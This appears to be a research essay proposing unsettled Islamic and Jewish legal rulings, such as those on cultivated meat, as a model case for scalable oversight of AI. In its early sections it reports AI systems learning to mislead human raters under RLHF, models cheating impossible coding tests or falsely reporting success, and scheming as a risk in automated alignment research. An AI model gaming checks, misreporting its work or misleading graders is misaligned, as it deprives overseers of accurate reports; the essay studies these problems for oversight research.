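# Unsettled religious rulings as a model for overseeing AI answers that experts cannot look up

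## The oversight problem and how religious law answers new questions

Islamic and Jewish law set religious rules for worship, food, family life, trade and much else. Scholars in both traditions have been writing rulings for well over a thousand years, and they still write new ones because people keep asking about things no earlier scholar had faced, such as organ transplants, paper money and using an electric switch on the Sabbath. The scholar who answers such a question reasons from the tradition's sources, using methods that colleagues recognise. Those colleagues then have to decide whether the ruling is sound, and although they are qualified to judge it, they cannot look up the answer in a book.

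People who supervise AI systems face a similar difficulty. They can check a sum against an answer key, but when a system answers a question that experts have not settled, there is no key, and a qualified person has to judge the answer by its reasoning. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not produce or fully check unaided. The proposal is to treat a new religious ruling, written by an AI system and graded by scholars of the tradition, as a model case of this problem.

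### When approval stops showing correctness

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models have reached and passed human level. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai et al., 2026) gives a legal example, in which a developer trains a language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and output a yes or no for whether the company broke each law. To check the output, a human expert would have to read the records too, which is far too expensive for a single training label. The supervisor in this example lacks only time. New religious rulings present a harder problem, because a supervisor can read everything and still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct.

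Approval matters because developers train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities. $R^*$ is whether the output is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating from a person with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the imitation of that rating. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$, but it raises $R^*$ only as far as the ratings follow correctness. They follow it closely when the judge can check the work, but a judge who cannot check it mostly rates fluency, confidence and the look of an argument.

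The best-known evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than its fame suggests. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long story, and ten minutes to judge its computer programs, before and after the model's RLHF training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. On the programs, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code in ICLR Blogposts, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the reward was never given the story. When the reviewers reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat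 the human study, and they do not dispute the general risk.

The size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' paper is therefore unreliable, but the repair is still informative. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the reviewers withheld the missing text again, but training on approval produced correct answers when both models had access to the story. This fits the simple account that approval teaches correctness only where someone or something can check the answers.

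*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It compares a model before and after RLHF and reports that more than 80% of responses earned the top rating afterwards, an increase of 48%. Misleading language increased too. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The result shows that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. The raters were not experts at the edge of their field, so the study leaves open how large this effect is when the rater is a specialist.

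### Fuzzy tasks and the two stand-ins

The fullest account of the tasks on which human approval misleads is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It examines a proposal by several AI researchers to let AI agents do more and more of the research into making AI systems behave as intended, with each generation of agents helping to show that the next one is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and they claim that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is scheming and nobody sabotages anything.

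Bowkis and colleagues start from the AI researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can easily recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria *and* on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example from the history of science is the luminiferous ether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905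 eventually forced them to drop it. Physics could recover from the mistake because experiments kept producing evidence, but a developer who wrongly judges an AI system safe may release it before any evidence corrects the error.

Human researchers make errors of this kind as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Developers train AI systems towards human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
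- An AI system may make alien mistakes, unlike those that reviewers have learned to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to go wrong together, so ten agreeing papers may amount to much less than ten pieces of evidence.
- The volume of output puts reviewers under pressure and hides connections between results.
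- Some arguments may rest on concepts that no human can follow.

The evidence for these arguments is uneven. A direct report supports the one about volume. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on topics in optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. On dishonesty, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from spring 2026. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the claim that reviewers will stop catching them is a forecast.

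They think developers could either train on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over to the hard ones, or improve the supervision of the hard tasks directly, which is the aim of scalable oversight. Either way, researchers need practice tasks that resemble the hard ones but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins.

One test uses a task that a domain expert can judge easily and a novice cannot. Novices supervise the AI system using the oversight method being tested, and the expert marks the result at the end. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the novice's and the expert's. Bowman and colleagues ran a small version in which participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer difficult exam questions and questions about a story too long to read in the time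 allowed. They beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures leave out one participant in each task who did better alone than the assistant did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the measure as how far the result under novice supervision falls short of the result under expert supervision.

The other stand-in is finished research whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, so the experimenter knows the answer but the model cannot have read it.

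*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that such oversight protocols have made progress in limited settings, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

### How a new ruling comes about in Islamic law

Both stand-ins require a field in which experts judge difficult reasoning and new questions keep arising. Religious law is such a field, and its scholars have written down their methods in unusual detail.

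*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) lists the main sources of Islamic law: the Qur'an, the reported words and practice of the Prophet Muhammad (the Sunnah), the consensus of scholars, and reasoning by analogy (*qiyas*). A school is a tradition within a religious law with shared sources, methods and past rulings. The four major Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) and the Shi'i traditions each have their own theory of how to use the sources.

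Jurists often decide new cases by analogy. The jurist starts with a known case and its ruling, identifies the feature that explains the ruling, shows that the new case shares it, and applies the same ruling. This feature is called the legal rationale, or *'illa* in Arabic. In the textbook example, the Qur'an forbids grape wine. If the rationale is that wine intoxicates, the prohibition extends to any other drink that intoxicates.

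The hard step is to find the rationale, because the texts often give a ruling without a reason. A well-known report has the Prophet forbid people to exchange gold for gold, silver for silver, wheat for wheat, barley for barley, dates for dates or salt for salt in unequal amounts. What do the six goods have in common? Hanafi jurists answered that people sell them by weight or by measure. Shafi'i jurists answered that gold and silver serve as money and that the other four are food. Now take a trader who wants to swap a larger quantity of iron for a smaller one. Iron goes by weight, so the Hanafi rationale forbids the exchange; iron is neither food nor money, so the Shafi'i rationale permits it. The two schools have the same text and the same method of analogy, and both derivations are in order. (A derivation is the whole chain of steps from a school's sources and methods to a ruling on a given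 case.)

Jurists also use methods other than analogy, and not every school accepts analogy. Where the texts give no specific guidance, some Sunni jurists argue from public interest, which al-Ghazali, a jurist and theologian who died in 1111, tied to five basic goods. Jurists in Twelver Shi'ism, the largest Shi'i branch, generally reject analogy from a rationale that the jurist has inferred, and they count reason as a separate source of law. A Twelver jurist may therefore reject as an error a step that a Hanafi jurist would accept as good reasoning.

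Most jurists of later centuries worked within a school of law. Rather than return to the Qur'an for each new case, they asked what the rulings of the school's founder and his students implied for it. Jurists call these new cases *nawazil*, which means roughly "things that befall", and use the same word for collections of rulings on them. Hanafi scholars sort their school's doctrine into three layers. The first is the rulings in the core books of Muhammad al-Shaybani, a student of the founder. The second is less firmly transmitted reports of the founders' views, and the third is the nawazil, in which later scholars ruled where the founders had left nothing. Abu al-Layth al-Samarqandi compiled an early collection of nawazil in the tenth century. Around 1500 the Maliki jurist al-Wansharisi gathered a vast number of fatwas, which are qualified jurists' answers to questions, from North Africa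 and Muslim Spain. Most of these fatwas began with a real person's problem. Modern jurists also use the word nawazil for questions about transplants and finance.

### How a new ruling comes about in Jewish law

Jewish law (*halakha*) is structured differently. Its central text after the Hebrew Bible is the Talmud, which consists of the Mishnah, a compilation of law from around the year 200, and several centuries of rabbinic discussion of it. The Talmud includes arguments as well as conclusions. It often gives two opposing opinions with the reasons for each, and quite often leaves the disagreement unresolved.

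Later scholars wrote codes to make the law easier to find. Maimonides wrote one in the twelfth century. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, printed in the 1560s, became the common reference, and Moses Isserles added notes where Ashkenazi (central and eastern European) practice differed from Sephardi practice. The codes cover ordinary cases. Questions that fall outside them, or on which earlier authorities are inconclusive, go to a *posek*, a scholar with the learning and standing to decide. The written answers are called responsa, a genre about 1,700 years old. Even the short responsa of the early medieval period usually cite a supporting passage of the Talmud, so a reader can see the basis for the decision.

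In a responsum, the posek argues largely from precedent. The posek looks for an earlier case that resembles the new one in the relevant respect, and must then address earlier cases that seem to support the opposite ruling, usually by showing how they differ from the new one in a way that matters. Older rulings carry more weight. On a widely held Orthodox view, scholars after the *Shulchan Aruch* may not contradict authorities from earlier periods without support from other early authorities, though some rabbis reject that rule.

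Electricity shows how this works. The Bible forbids kindling a fire on the Sabbath. Maimonides had classed a smith's heating of metal as burning, so when electric light arrived, many authorities treated a glowing filament the same way and forbade people to switch on a bulb. That precedent does not cover an appliance in which nothing glows. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a leading authority of the mid-twentieth century, argued that completing a circuit is a form of building, which Sabbath law also forbids. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach replied that nobody builds a thing in order to open and close it all day. He also found the other arguments for a prohibition weak, but still told people to keep to the accepted practice of not using the switch. The two men gave the same practical instruction for different reasons, so a grader who checked only the instruction would miss their disagreement.

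Jewish law has no exact counterpart to the four Sunni schools, but its communities follow different authorities and decide questions accordingly. Knowing the community, like knowing the school, lets a grader determine which earlier rulings bind and which arguments count.

### Settled, disputed and new

From the grader's side, questions in both traditions fall into three kinds, according to what a grader can look up.

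A question is settled for a particular school when that school has an accepted ruling on it. The grader compares the AI system's answer with that ruling, which serves as what researchers call a reference answer. Two schools can settle the same question differently. The Hanafi and Shafi'i schools, for example, have opposite settled rulings on the exchange of iron.

A disputed question is one on which recognised authorities within the school have taken different positions and none has prevailed. For example, authorities disagree about why it is wrong to close an electric circuit on the Sabbath. The grader can look up the positions and catch an answer that misreports one or attributes it to the wrong scholar, but has no reference answer for choosing between them.

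A new question is one on which nobody with authority has yet ruled. The grader can look up the premises, such as a verse, a Talmudic passage or a founder's ruling on a related case, but not the conclusion. Meat grown from animal cells was such a question for a time. Unsettled questions are either disputed or new.

Over time, new questions usually acquire rulings that a grader can look up. Electric light was new in the 1880s, but a few decades later a grader could have consulted many responsa on it. A question can also look new when it isn't, because collections such as al-Wansharisi's are huge and an old volume may hold a ruling that the grader has never come across. A search that finds nothing is evidence that a question is new, but not proof, so an experimenter who needs new questions should ask several scholars of the school and expect to be wrong occasionally.

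### The comparison, part by part

A school of religious law corresponds to an AI system's specification, the document in which a developer sets out how the system should behave. OpenAI has a "model spec" and Anthropic a "constitution". Like a school's sources, a specification has a limited number of principles and examples, and situations arise that its writers did not foresee. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest published case for taking this likeness seriously. It observes that law and AI alignment share the problem of applying high-level principles faithfully in new circumstances, and proposes adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason. The paper focuses on the AI system that does the interpreting, while the religious comparison focuses on the person who has to grade it.

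The scholar corresponds to the human overseer. An insider grader, meaning a scholar trained in a school who judges answers by that school's standards, asks whether a ruling follows from what the school accepts, even if the grader would have ruled differently. Elmahjub and colleagues make a similar argument about testing AI systems in Islamic law. Because the schools' methods yield different and equally valid rulings, they argue, an evaluator should assess how coherent the reasoning is within each school instead of measuring it against a single correct answer. An overseer who applies a specification likewise needs to judge whether an answer follows from it, even if they would have answered differently. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because scholars usually grade their peers, while scalable oversight concerns a judge who is less capable than the author of the work.

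The derivation corresponds to the reasoning an AI system gives for its answer. By custom, a derivation shows its sources and steps, so a grader can inspect more than the conclusion. AI systems can write in the same form, stating the source, the rationale, the new case and the ruling.

Settled law readily supplies the first of the Institute's two stand-ins, since a layperson can supervise an AI system's answer on a settled Hanafi question and a Hanafi scholar can mark it. A question that was unsettled when the model's training data ended, and on which the school has since ruled, is a fair equivalent of the second, the finished research project. A question that is still new fits neither, because the expert has no answer either. That makes it closer than both stand-ins to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but it lacks what made them useful, which was someone who knew the answer.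 An experimenter can still measure whether graders agree, whether they find errors planted in a derivation, and whether an assistant helps them find more. The experimenter cannot measure whether graders approved the right ruling until the school has ruled, and even then the school's ruling is another human judgement.

It is also too early to call new rulings hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They are plainly fuzzy, but the definition also requires that human judgement on them be systematically flawed, and the lack of an answer key does not show that. Scholars of a school may be very good at telling a sound new derivation from an unsound one. They may also share blind spots that an AI system trained on their approval would learn to exploit. Nobody seems to have measured how reliable their judgement is.

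All of this is a proposal. No published experiment appears to have used unsettled religious rulings to test an oversight method, and neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Elmahjub and colleagues suggests one. The methods of derivation come from the traditions' literature, and the facts about approval and error come from experiments on reading questions, computer programs and chat assistants. Connecting the two is an inference, and it could fail at any of the three correspondences.

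## What a grader of a new ruling can and cannot check

In 2013 Mark Post, a researcher at Maastricht University, presented a hamburger that he had grown from cattle cells. The classical codes of Islamic and Jewish law never mention such meat, and within about ten years scholars were disputing whether believers may eat it. Several authorities have ruled that they may under certain conditions, and most have published enough of their reasoning for another scholar to go through it step by step.

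### The rulings so far

*The Kashrut of Cultured Meat* (Nevins, 2017) gave an early ruling on cultured meat for Conservative Judaism, whose law committee adopted it that November. In January 2023 Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, David Lau, ruled on the beef of one company, Aleph Farms, in an 11-page letter that Gross describes in detail in *Kosher cheeseburgers?*. Next, the Orthodox Union (OU), an American body that certifies kosher food, accepted the chicken cells of an Israeli company, SuperMeat, as a basis for kosher meat, as Food Industry Executive reported in *Orthodox Union SuperMeat cell line meets mehadrin kosher standards* (2023). Rabbi Menachem Genack, who runs the OU's kosher division, explained its policy the following summer in Jewish Action's *High Steaks*.

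On the Islamic side, Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS) issued the country's first ruling on the question, *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024), as Malay Mail (2024) reported. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Shari’ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025) came out of a session in Doha in May 2025. The Academy belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim states. FoodBev reports a later fatwa from Malaysia.

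| Ruling | Where the cells may come from | Other conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative law committee, 2017 | A kosher species; the ban on flesh from a living animal does not pass to later cells | Counts as meat, because of doubt |
| Chief Rabbi Lau, 2023 | Early cow embryos | Aleph Farms' process only; neither meat nor dairy (*parve*), unless the company sells it as real meat |
| Orthodox Union, 2023–24 | A kosher animal after ritual slaughter, or a fertilised hen's egg before blood spots appear | Kosher supervision; beef counts as meat, egg-derived chicken undecided |
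| Singapore, 2024 | An animal that Muslims may eat | Every ingredient halal; product clean and non-toxic |
| Fiqh Academy, 2025 | A living animal that Muslims may eat, or a slaughtered one | No forbidden growth medium, such as flowing blood; expert supervision; no replacement of ordinary meat |
| Malaysia, after the Academy | An animal slaughtered by Islamic rules | No blood serum or other forbidden ingredients |

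These rulings give permission in principle. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Not halal just yet* (2024) reported within weeks of the Singapore fatwa that a product would have to meet "more rigorous" requirements before MUIS certified it as halal. New Jersey Jewish News' *Is it really kosher?* reported that the OU had likewise approved SuperMeat's process as a concept but had not certified anything.

### Facts, citations and readings

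A derivation starts with the facts of the case, which a grader can look up but would not know from legal training. A summary may omit a detail on which the law depends. According to a Reuters report, Lincoln Daily News' *Meat cultivated from cow cells is kosher, Israel's chief rabbi rules*, Aleph Farms collects its cells from a living animal. Gross says they come from embryos. Confino, in *Fake meat wins kosher approval*, traces them to a fertilised egg from a Black Angus cow named Lucy. This reconciles the two accounts, because the cow is alive and the cells come from her embryo. Jewish law forbids people to eat flesh from a living animal, but Lau held that the ban does not apply here because an embryo is a separate entity from its mother. A grader who knew only the Reuters version would think he had overlooked an obvious prohibition.

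The rabbis who advised the OU went to see SuperMeat's process, and Singapore's committee visited a plant to look at the bioreactors. In *Opening speech by Mufti Dr Nazirudin Mohd Nasir* (2024), Nazirudin, Singapore's mufti and senior Islamic jurist, calls understanding the new facts one of the most challenging parts of issuing fatwas today. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) finds the same worry in al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist who held that even a skilled legal theorist should not issue fatwas without practical experience, because the theorist may misunderstand what happened.

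Some of the facts are forecasts. MUIS counts environmental benefit in cultured meat's favour, and *From Lab to Table* (2024), its booklet explaining the fatwa, cites an estimate that a few cells could yield 175 million burger patties, which would otherwise take about 440,000 cattle. A grader can follow the footnote to the web page of a venture called the Halal Cultured Meat Project, but can check little beyond that, since MUIS itself describes the industry as nascent.

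Citations are the easiest part to check, because the grader can open the book, see whether the passage exists and compare the wording. *Lab Grown Meat*, Nevins's summary on his own website, gives the committee's vote as 21–1, while the responsum records 20–1 and names the twenty rabbis in favour. Anyone who reads both pages can catch the mistake without knowing any Jewish law.

Reading a source correctly takes training. MUIS starts from a verse of the Qur'an (6:145) that limits forbidden food to carrion, running blood, pork and offerings made in a name other than God's. Scholars drew from it the maxim that beneficial things are permissible by default. A grader can look up both the verse and the maxim, but neither settles whether a cell from a living cow counts as carrion. Omran and colleagues explain that jurists in all four Sunni schools begin by classing a text as unequivocal or equivocal,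 both in how it was transmitted and in what it means. They can use analogy or public interest only if the text is equivocal, so a mistake in classing it can invalidate every later step.

A Talmudic story in the Jewish debate shows how much a reading can add to a text. Two thighs of meat came down from heaven to Rabbi Shimon ben Halafta, who asked in the study hall whether they were kosher. The sages answered that nothing unkosher comes down from heaven. Asher Weiss, an Israeli rabbinical judge who advises the OU, notes that nobody in the story asked whether a thigh that came from no animal was meat, and he infers that whatever has the characteristics of meat is meat. This is an argument from silence, and a trained grader could object that the sages were asked about kosher status and had no reason to discuss anything else. Other scholars might reject the objection, but they would recognise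 it as a professional one.

### Choosing the rationale

The OU's advisers disagree over what makes something meat. Jewish law forbids mixing meat and milk. The ban is biblical for beef, and the rabbis later extended it to poultry because poultry resembles meat and people might confuse the two. Weiss holds that cultivated beef is meat in the full biblical sense. Hershel Schachter, a senior Talmud teacher at Yeshiva University, holds that it is meat only by rabbinic law, like poultry. Jewish Action does not report Schachter disputing the story of the thighs or Weiss disputing the rule on poultry. Each can accept every text the other cites and still disagree, because the texts do not state which feature of ordinary beef brings it under the biblical ban.

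A grader can test a proposed rationale against settled cases. Suppose a derivation claims that a food is meat if it comes from an animal. Milk comes from an animal and is not meat, as Genack points out, so this rationale fails. Suppose it claims instead that a food is meat if it looks like meat. A plant-based burger looks like meat, but the OU does not treat it as meat and worries only that it may mislead onlookers. Weiss's fuller version, which asks for all the characteristics of meat, survives both tests. So does a rationale that some rabbis hold, according to New Jersey Jewish News, on which the product comes from an animal but is not an animal's meat. (Schachter may reason this way about the biblical ban; Jewish Action gives his conclusion without his argument.)

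Ordinary cases cannot show which of the two surviving rationales is right, because until recently everything with all the characteristics of meat had also grown as part of an animal. The debate therefore relies heavily on a story about a miracle, a rare case in the sources where one feature appears without the other. A specification for an AI system can have the same gap. Its examples may fit two different principles equally well, and when a case arises where the principles give different answers, a grader has only an opinion about which one the writers meant.

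Weiss and Schachter would both keep cultivated beef away from cheese, so the difference between them is easy to miss in practice. It appears in cases such as cooking the meat in milk to feed an animal, which the *Shulchan Aruch* forbids with beef but allows with poultry. The OU chose the stricter position and treats cultivated beef as biblical meat.

Whether the first cells must come from a slaughtered animal also depends on the choice of rationale. *The Halakhic Discussion of the Status of Laboratory-Produced Meat* (Cherlow, 2020) describes two alternatives, that the meat continues the original cell and keeps its legal status, or that it has lost that identity and is simply a laboratory product. The OU requires slaughter, while Nevins concludes that the ban on flesh from a living animal does not carry over to cells grown from the original. But Nevins also requires a kosher species, so in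 his view the meat keeps one property of the original cell and loses another. A grader would look closely at his reason for treating the two differently. Tzohar, an Israeli organisation of Orthodox rabbis, reports that leading authorities disagree on whether replication cancels the cells' status, and declines to decide.

### Analogy, weighing and conclusion

Once a derivation has fixed its rationale, the grader has to check whether the new case shares the relevant feature. Tzohar reasons that a fertilised hen's egg is kosher and parve, and that the same seems to hold for the very early embryo of a cow. But a cow's embryo, unlike a hen's egg, normally develops inside the mother. Training in how the law treats eggs and foetuses helps a great deal in judging whether this difference matters, though trained scholars can still disagree. MUIS states that jurists permit an embryo from a hen's egg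 without slaughter. However, Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab-Grown Meat Can Be Kosher or Halal, According to Religious Authorities* reports that Sharia scholars decided one company's chicken was not halal because its cells came from a chick embryo.

Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes on logic and Jewish law, thinks scholars can grade this kind of reasoning even when they cannot agree on a ruling. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he argues that most practical cases have no single true conclusion, but that the arguments for a conclusion can still be right or wrong. He suggests letting a machine rule on various cases and having qualified rabbis evaluate the results. His view supports grading derivations, but he offers it as a description of how Jewish law works and has not measured whether rabbis agree about which arguments are good.

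A grader has the least to go on when a ruling weighs competing principles. Cherlow asks whether the importance of developing cultivated meat should influence the legal position on it. Kenigsberg and Zivotofsky (2023) reply in *A Further Look at the Question of Cultured Meat* that benefits to the environment and animals, however real, cannot replace basic analysis of what is forbidden. MUIS, by contrast, names protecting the environment as one of the principles underlying its fatwa. A grader can look up whether a school recognises a principle, and a trained grader can judge whether the school lets it count at this stage of the argument. But how much it should count against a rival principle is a matter of opinion.

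A grader can partly check the conclusion by seeing whether it follows from the earlier steps and whether it goes further than they allow. FoodBev describes Malaysia's fatwa as in line with the Academy's, although Malaysia requires slaughtered animals and the Academy does not. Lau limited his ruling to Aleph Farms' current process, so a statement that "cultivated meat is parve" would overstate it. The Academy's resolution names two earlier resolutions, on the transformation of substances and on cloning, and then lists its conditions with no argument in between, so a scholar can agree or disagree with it but cannot grade its derivation.

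A grader also needs the right training for each step. Omran and colleagues describe six ranks of jurist, following the modern scholar Wahba al-Zuhayli. The jurist of fatwa applies a school's existing rulings without mastering the reasons behind them. The jurist of preference weighs conflicting views, and the restricted jurist extends the school's logic to questions it has not addressed. Under this scheme, a jurist of fatwa could verify the citations in a new ruling but would be a poor judge of its analogy. An experimenter who recruited "qualified muftis" without asking about rank might therefore find disagreement caused by the choice of graders.

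### What a derivation leaves out

All of these checks apply to what the author wrote. A grader can catch a false citation by looking it up, but can catch an omission only by already knowing what is missing or finding it. Checking a derivation with twelve citations takes twelve look-ups. To confirm that no relevant source was left out, the grader has to search everything in the tradition that might bear on the case and judge the relevance of whatever turns up.

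The Academy's resolution permits cells from a living animal, but it does not mention a well-known saying of the Prophet that classes whatever people cut from a living animal as carrion. The scholars in Doha will have known the saying, and their research papers may explain why it does not apply to a few cells. But a reader who did not know the saying would find nothing in the resolution's list of conditions to show that something was missing.

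A grader can find gaps in a ruling more easily with an independent list of sources. For Jewish law, *Cultured Meat* (Bartov and Fuchs, 2023) maps nine groups of sources and analogies, including things that grow from a forbidden thing, the egg of an unkosher bird, products with both a permitted and a forbidden cause, and miraculous meat. *'Cultured Meat' Produced from Placental Stem Cells* (Weitman, 2022) adds precedents from modern kosher certification, such as vitamin D and chymosin, an enzyme that sets cheese. A ruling that discussed only the passage about the heavenly thighs could quote and interpret it correctly but leave out most of this material.

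*A review of the discussions on cultivated meat from the Islamic perspective* identifies five themes in scholars' debates, including whether making such meat alters God's creation. MUIS's booklet covers the other four but not that one. The committee may have thought the objection too weak to answer. So a grader who finds an omission still has to judge whether the missing material would have changed the ruling.

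Analogies are harder to search for than sources, because a grader must think of the comparison before looking it up. In Abraham, in *Cultured Meat*, a reader of the rabbi's website challenges Lau's parve ruling by comparing cultivated beef to poultry. Maimonides explained the ban on poultry with milk as a precaution against people mixing real meat with milk, and the same fear seems to apply to cultivated beef. Gross reports that Lau considered the danger of habit, but used it to deny parve status only to products sold as real meat. The reader asks why the fear should lead to a general ban for poultry but only a marketing rule for cultivated beef.

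Nazirudin hopes that language models can help scholars notice such gaps. His office is training them on Singapore's fatwas and methods so that they can identify the important aspects of a new question. He reports no results. An assistant that resembles the system under review may miss what that system missed.

Bowkis and colleagues warned that training a model for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. If graders catch false citations but overlook omissions, a model that learns from their approval should become accurate in what it cites and selective about what it mentions. An experimenter could test the premise of this prediction by taking sound derivations, inserting a false citation into some and removing an important source from others, and comparing how often graders notice.

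### Sources instead of answers

Moshe Koppel met the same two problems when his AI lab, Dicta, combined its digital library of Jewish texts with a language model to produce reliable answers to questions of Jewish law. In *Saving Torah Lishma*, he writes that the system worked better than the team expected, but rabbis wanted sources and were annoyed that it gave them rulings. Ordinary users went straight to the answer without studying the sources.

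Koppel responded with three rules for a new version. Every claim must rest on an authoritative source the user can retrieve. The tool must present the full range of opinion within a library the user chooses, such as Sephardi rulings or those of a particular period. By default, it must give no conclusion, though the user can ask for one after seeing the sources.

The rule about retrievable sources deals with false citations, and the rule about the full range of opinion deals with omissions, which Koppel calls "hidden curation" by the AI. The second rule is much harder to enforce, because a user can open a cited source and see whether it supports the claim but cannot tell from a list of opinions whether one is missing. Choosing the library by community may also exclude the best analogy for a new question, if that analogy is in another community's books. Koppel describes reactions and plans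 but reports no measurements, so his account is good evidence of what these rabbis wanted but weak evidence that the rules make their checking more accurate.

### When colleagues cannot follow the argument

A grader may have every source and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The Talmud describes this in a passage about Rabbi Meir, who taught in the second century (Eruvin 13b). Rabbi Aha bar Hanina, who lived later, says that Rabbi Meir had no equal in his generation and asks why the sages did not fix the law by his view. The answer is that "his colleagues were unable to ascertain the profundity of his opinion" (Koren translation, as adapted in Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law*). Sefaria's *The Oral Talmud with Benay Lappe and Dan Libenson Episode 13* translates this more literally, saying they could not "stand on the end of his mind". Rabbi Meir would call an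 impure thing pure, or a pure thing impure, and justify either ruling.

Bayes' rule shows why this troubled them. Suppose a scholar finds a convincing argument for a correct ruling with probability $p$ and for an incorrect one with probability $q$. A colleague who hears a convincing argument should then multiply the odds that the ruling is correct by $p/q$. For most scholars, $p$ is well above $q$, so a convincing argument is good evidence. For someone who can justify either side equally well, the ratio is 1, and the colleague learns nothing from the argument about which side is right. Overseers would have the same problem with an AI system that could argue convincingly for any answer.

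The passage shows that a legal tradition could honour a scholar's ability and still decline to adopt conclusions his peers could not verify, but it does not show that this was wise. If Rabbi Meir was the best mind of his generation, his colleagues may have passed over rulings that were better than their own. The same tractate also has general rules that favour Rabbi Yehuda and Rabbi Yose over him. The Steinsaltz Center (2013) says such rules came from the sages' review of the principles behind each scholar's rulings. If so, they understood him well enough to disagree with him. He was also a colleague arguing in good faith, and nobody had trained him to win approval.

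The same page of the Talmud has a clever argument that does fail. A student at Yavneh could give 150 reasons why a certain creeping animal was pure, although Leviticus declares it impure. Ravina, a later sage, argues that a snake is pure even though it kills and so adds to the impurity in the world, so a creeping animal that does not kill should certainly be pure. The Talmud's answer is that the snake does only what a thorn does. A thorn can also kill, and nobody counts that towards impurity, so killing is irrelevant to whether an animal is pure. Ravina's colleagues knew from Leviticus that his conclusion was false, so they had reason to keep looking for the bad step. A grader of a new ruling has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is a bad step.

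## What existing tests of AI on religious law measure

Researchers who test AI systems on religious law have mostly avoided this difficulty by asking about settled questions, usually with reference answers taken from a classical book or an encyclopedia. Such tests show how much of a school's existing law a system knows, but much less about whether it can derive a sound ruling on a new question, or whether a grader could tell if it had.

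### What IslamicLegalBench asks

IslamicLegalBench, which Elmahjub and colleagues released in February 2026, covers seven schools, four of them Sunni. An expert in Islamic law read 38 legal texts from the eighth to the twentieth century and extracted 271 question-and-answer pairs, which the team turned into 718 test items. They preferred books that people rarely discuss online and keep 80% of the items private, so that models are less likely to have memorised the material.

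Nine language models, the newest from autumn 2025, answered without a search tool. Most questions name a book, and often a page, but the prompt does not include the text. The team ran the test once with the question alone and once with a few worked examples. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. Only fully correct answers count towards the main score. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.65% with examples, and the weakest model scored 31%.

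The table shows what GPT-5 had to do for that score. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Difficulty for a human scholar | Task | Items | GPT-5 correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Name a book's school, author or century | 146 | 125 |
| Low | Say whether a book treats a topic | 267 | 250 |
| Low | Say which other jurists the author cites | 83 | 39 |
| Low | State a maxim or article | 13 | 8 |
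| Moderate | List the conditions for a valid contract or act | 34 | 16 |
| Moderate | Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 12 |
| Moderate | Summarise what a legal code provides | 57 | 33 |
| High | Explain the rationale of a ruling | 63 | 49 |
| High | Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 6 |
| High | Compare schools or authorities | 5 | 3 |
| High | Connect a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 12 |

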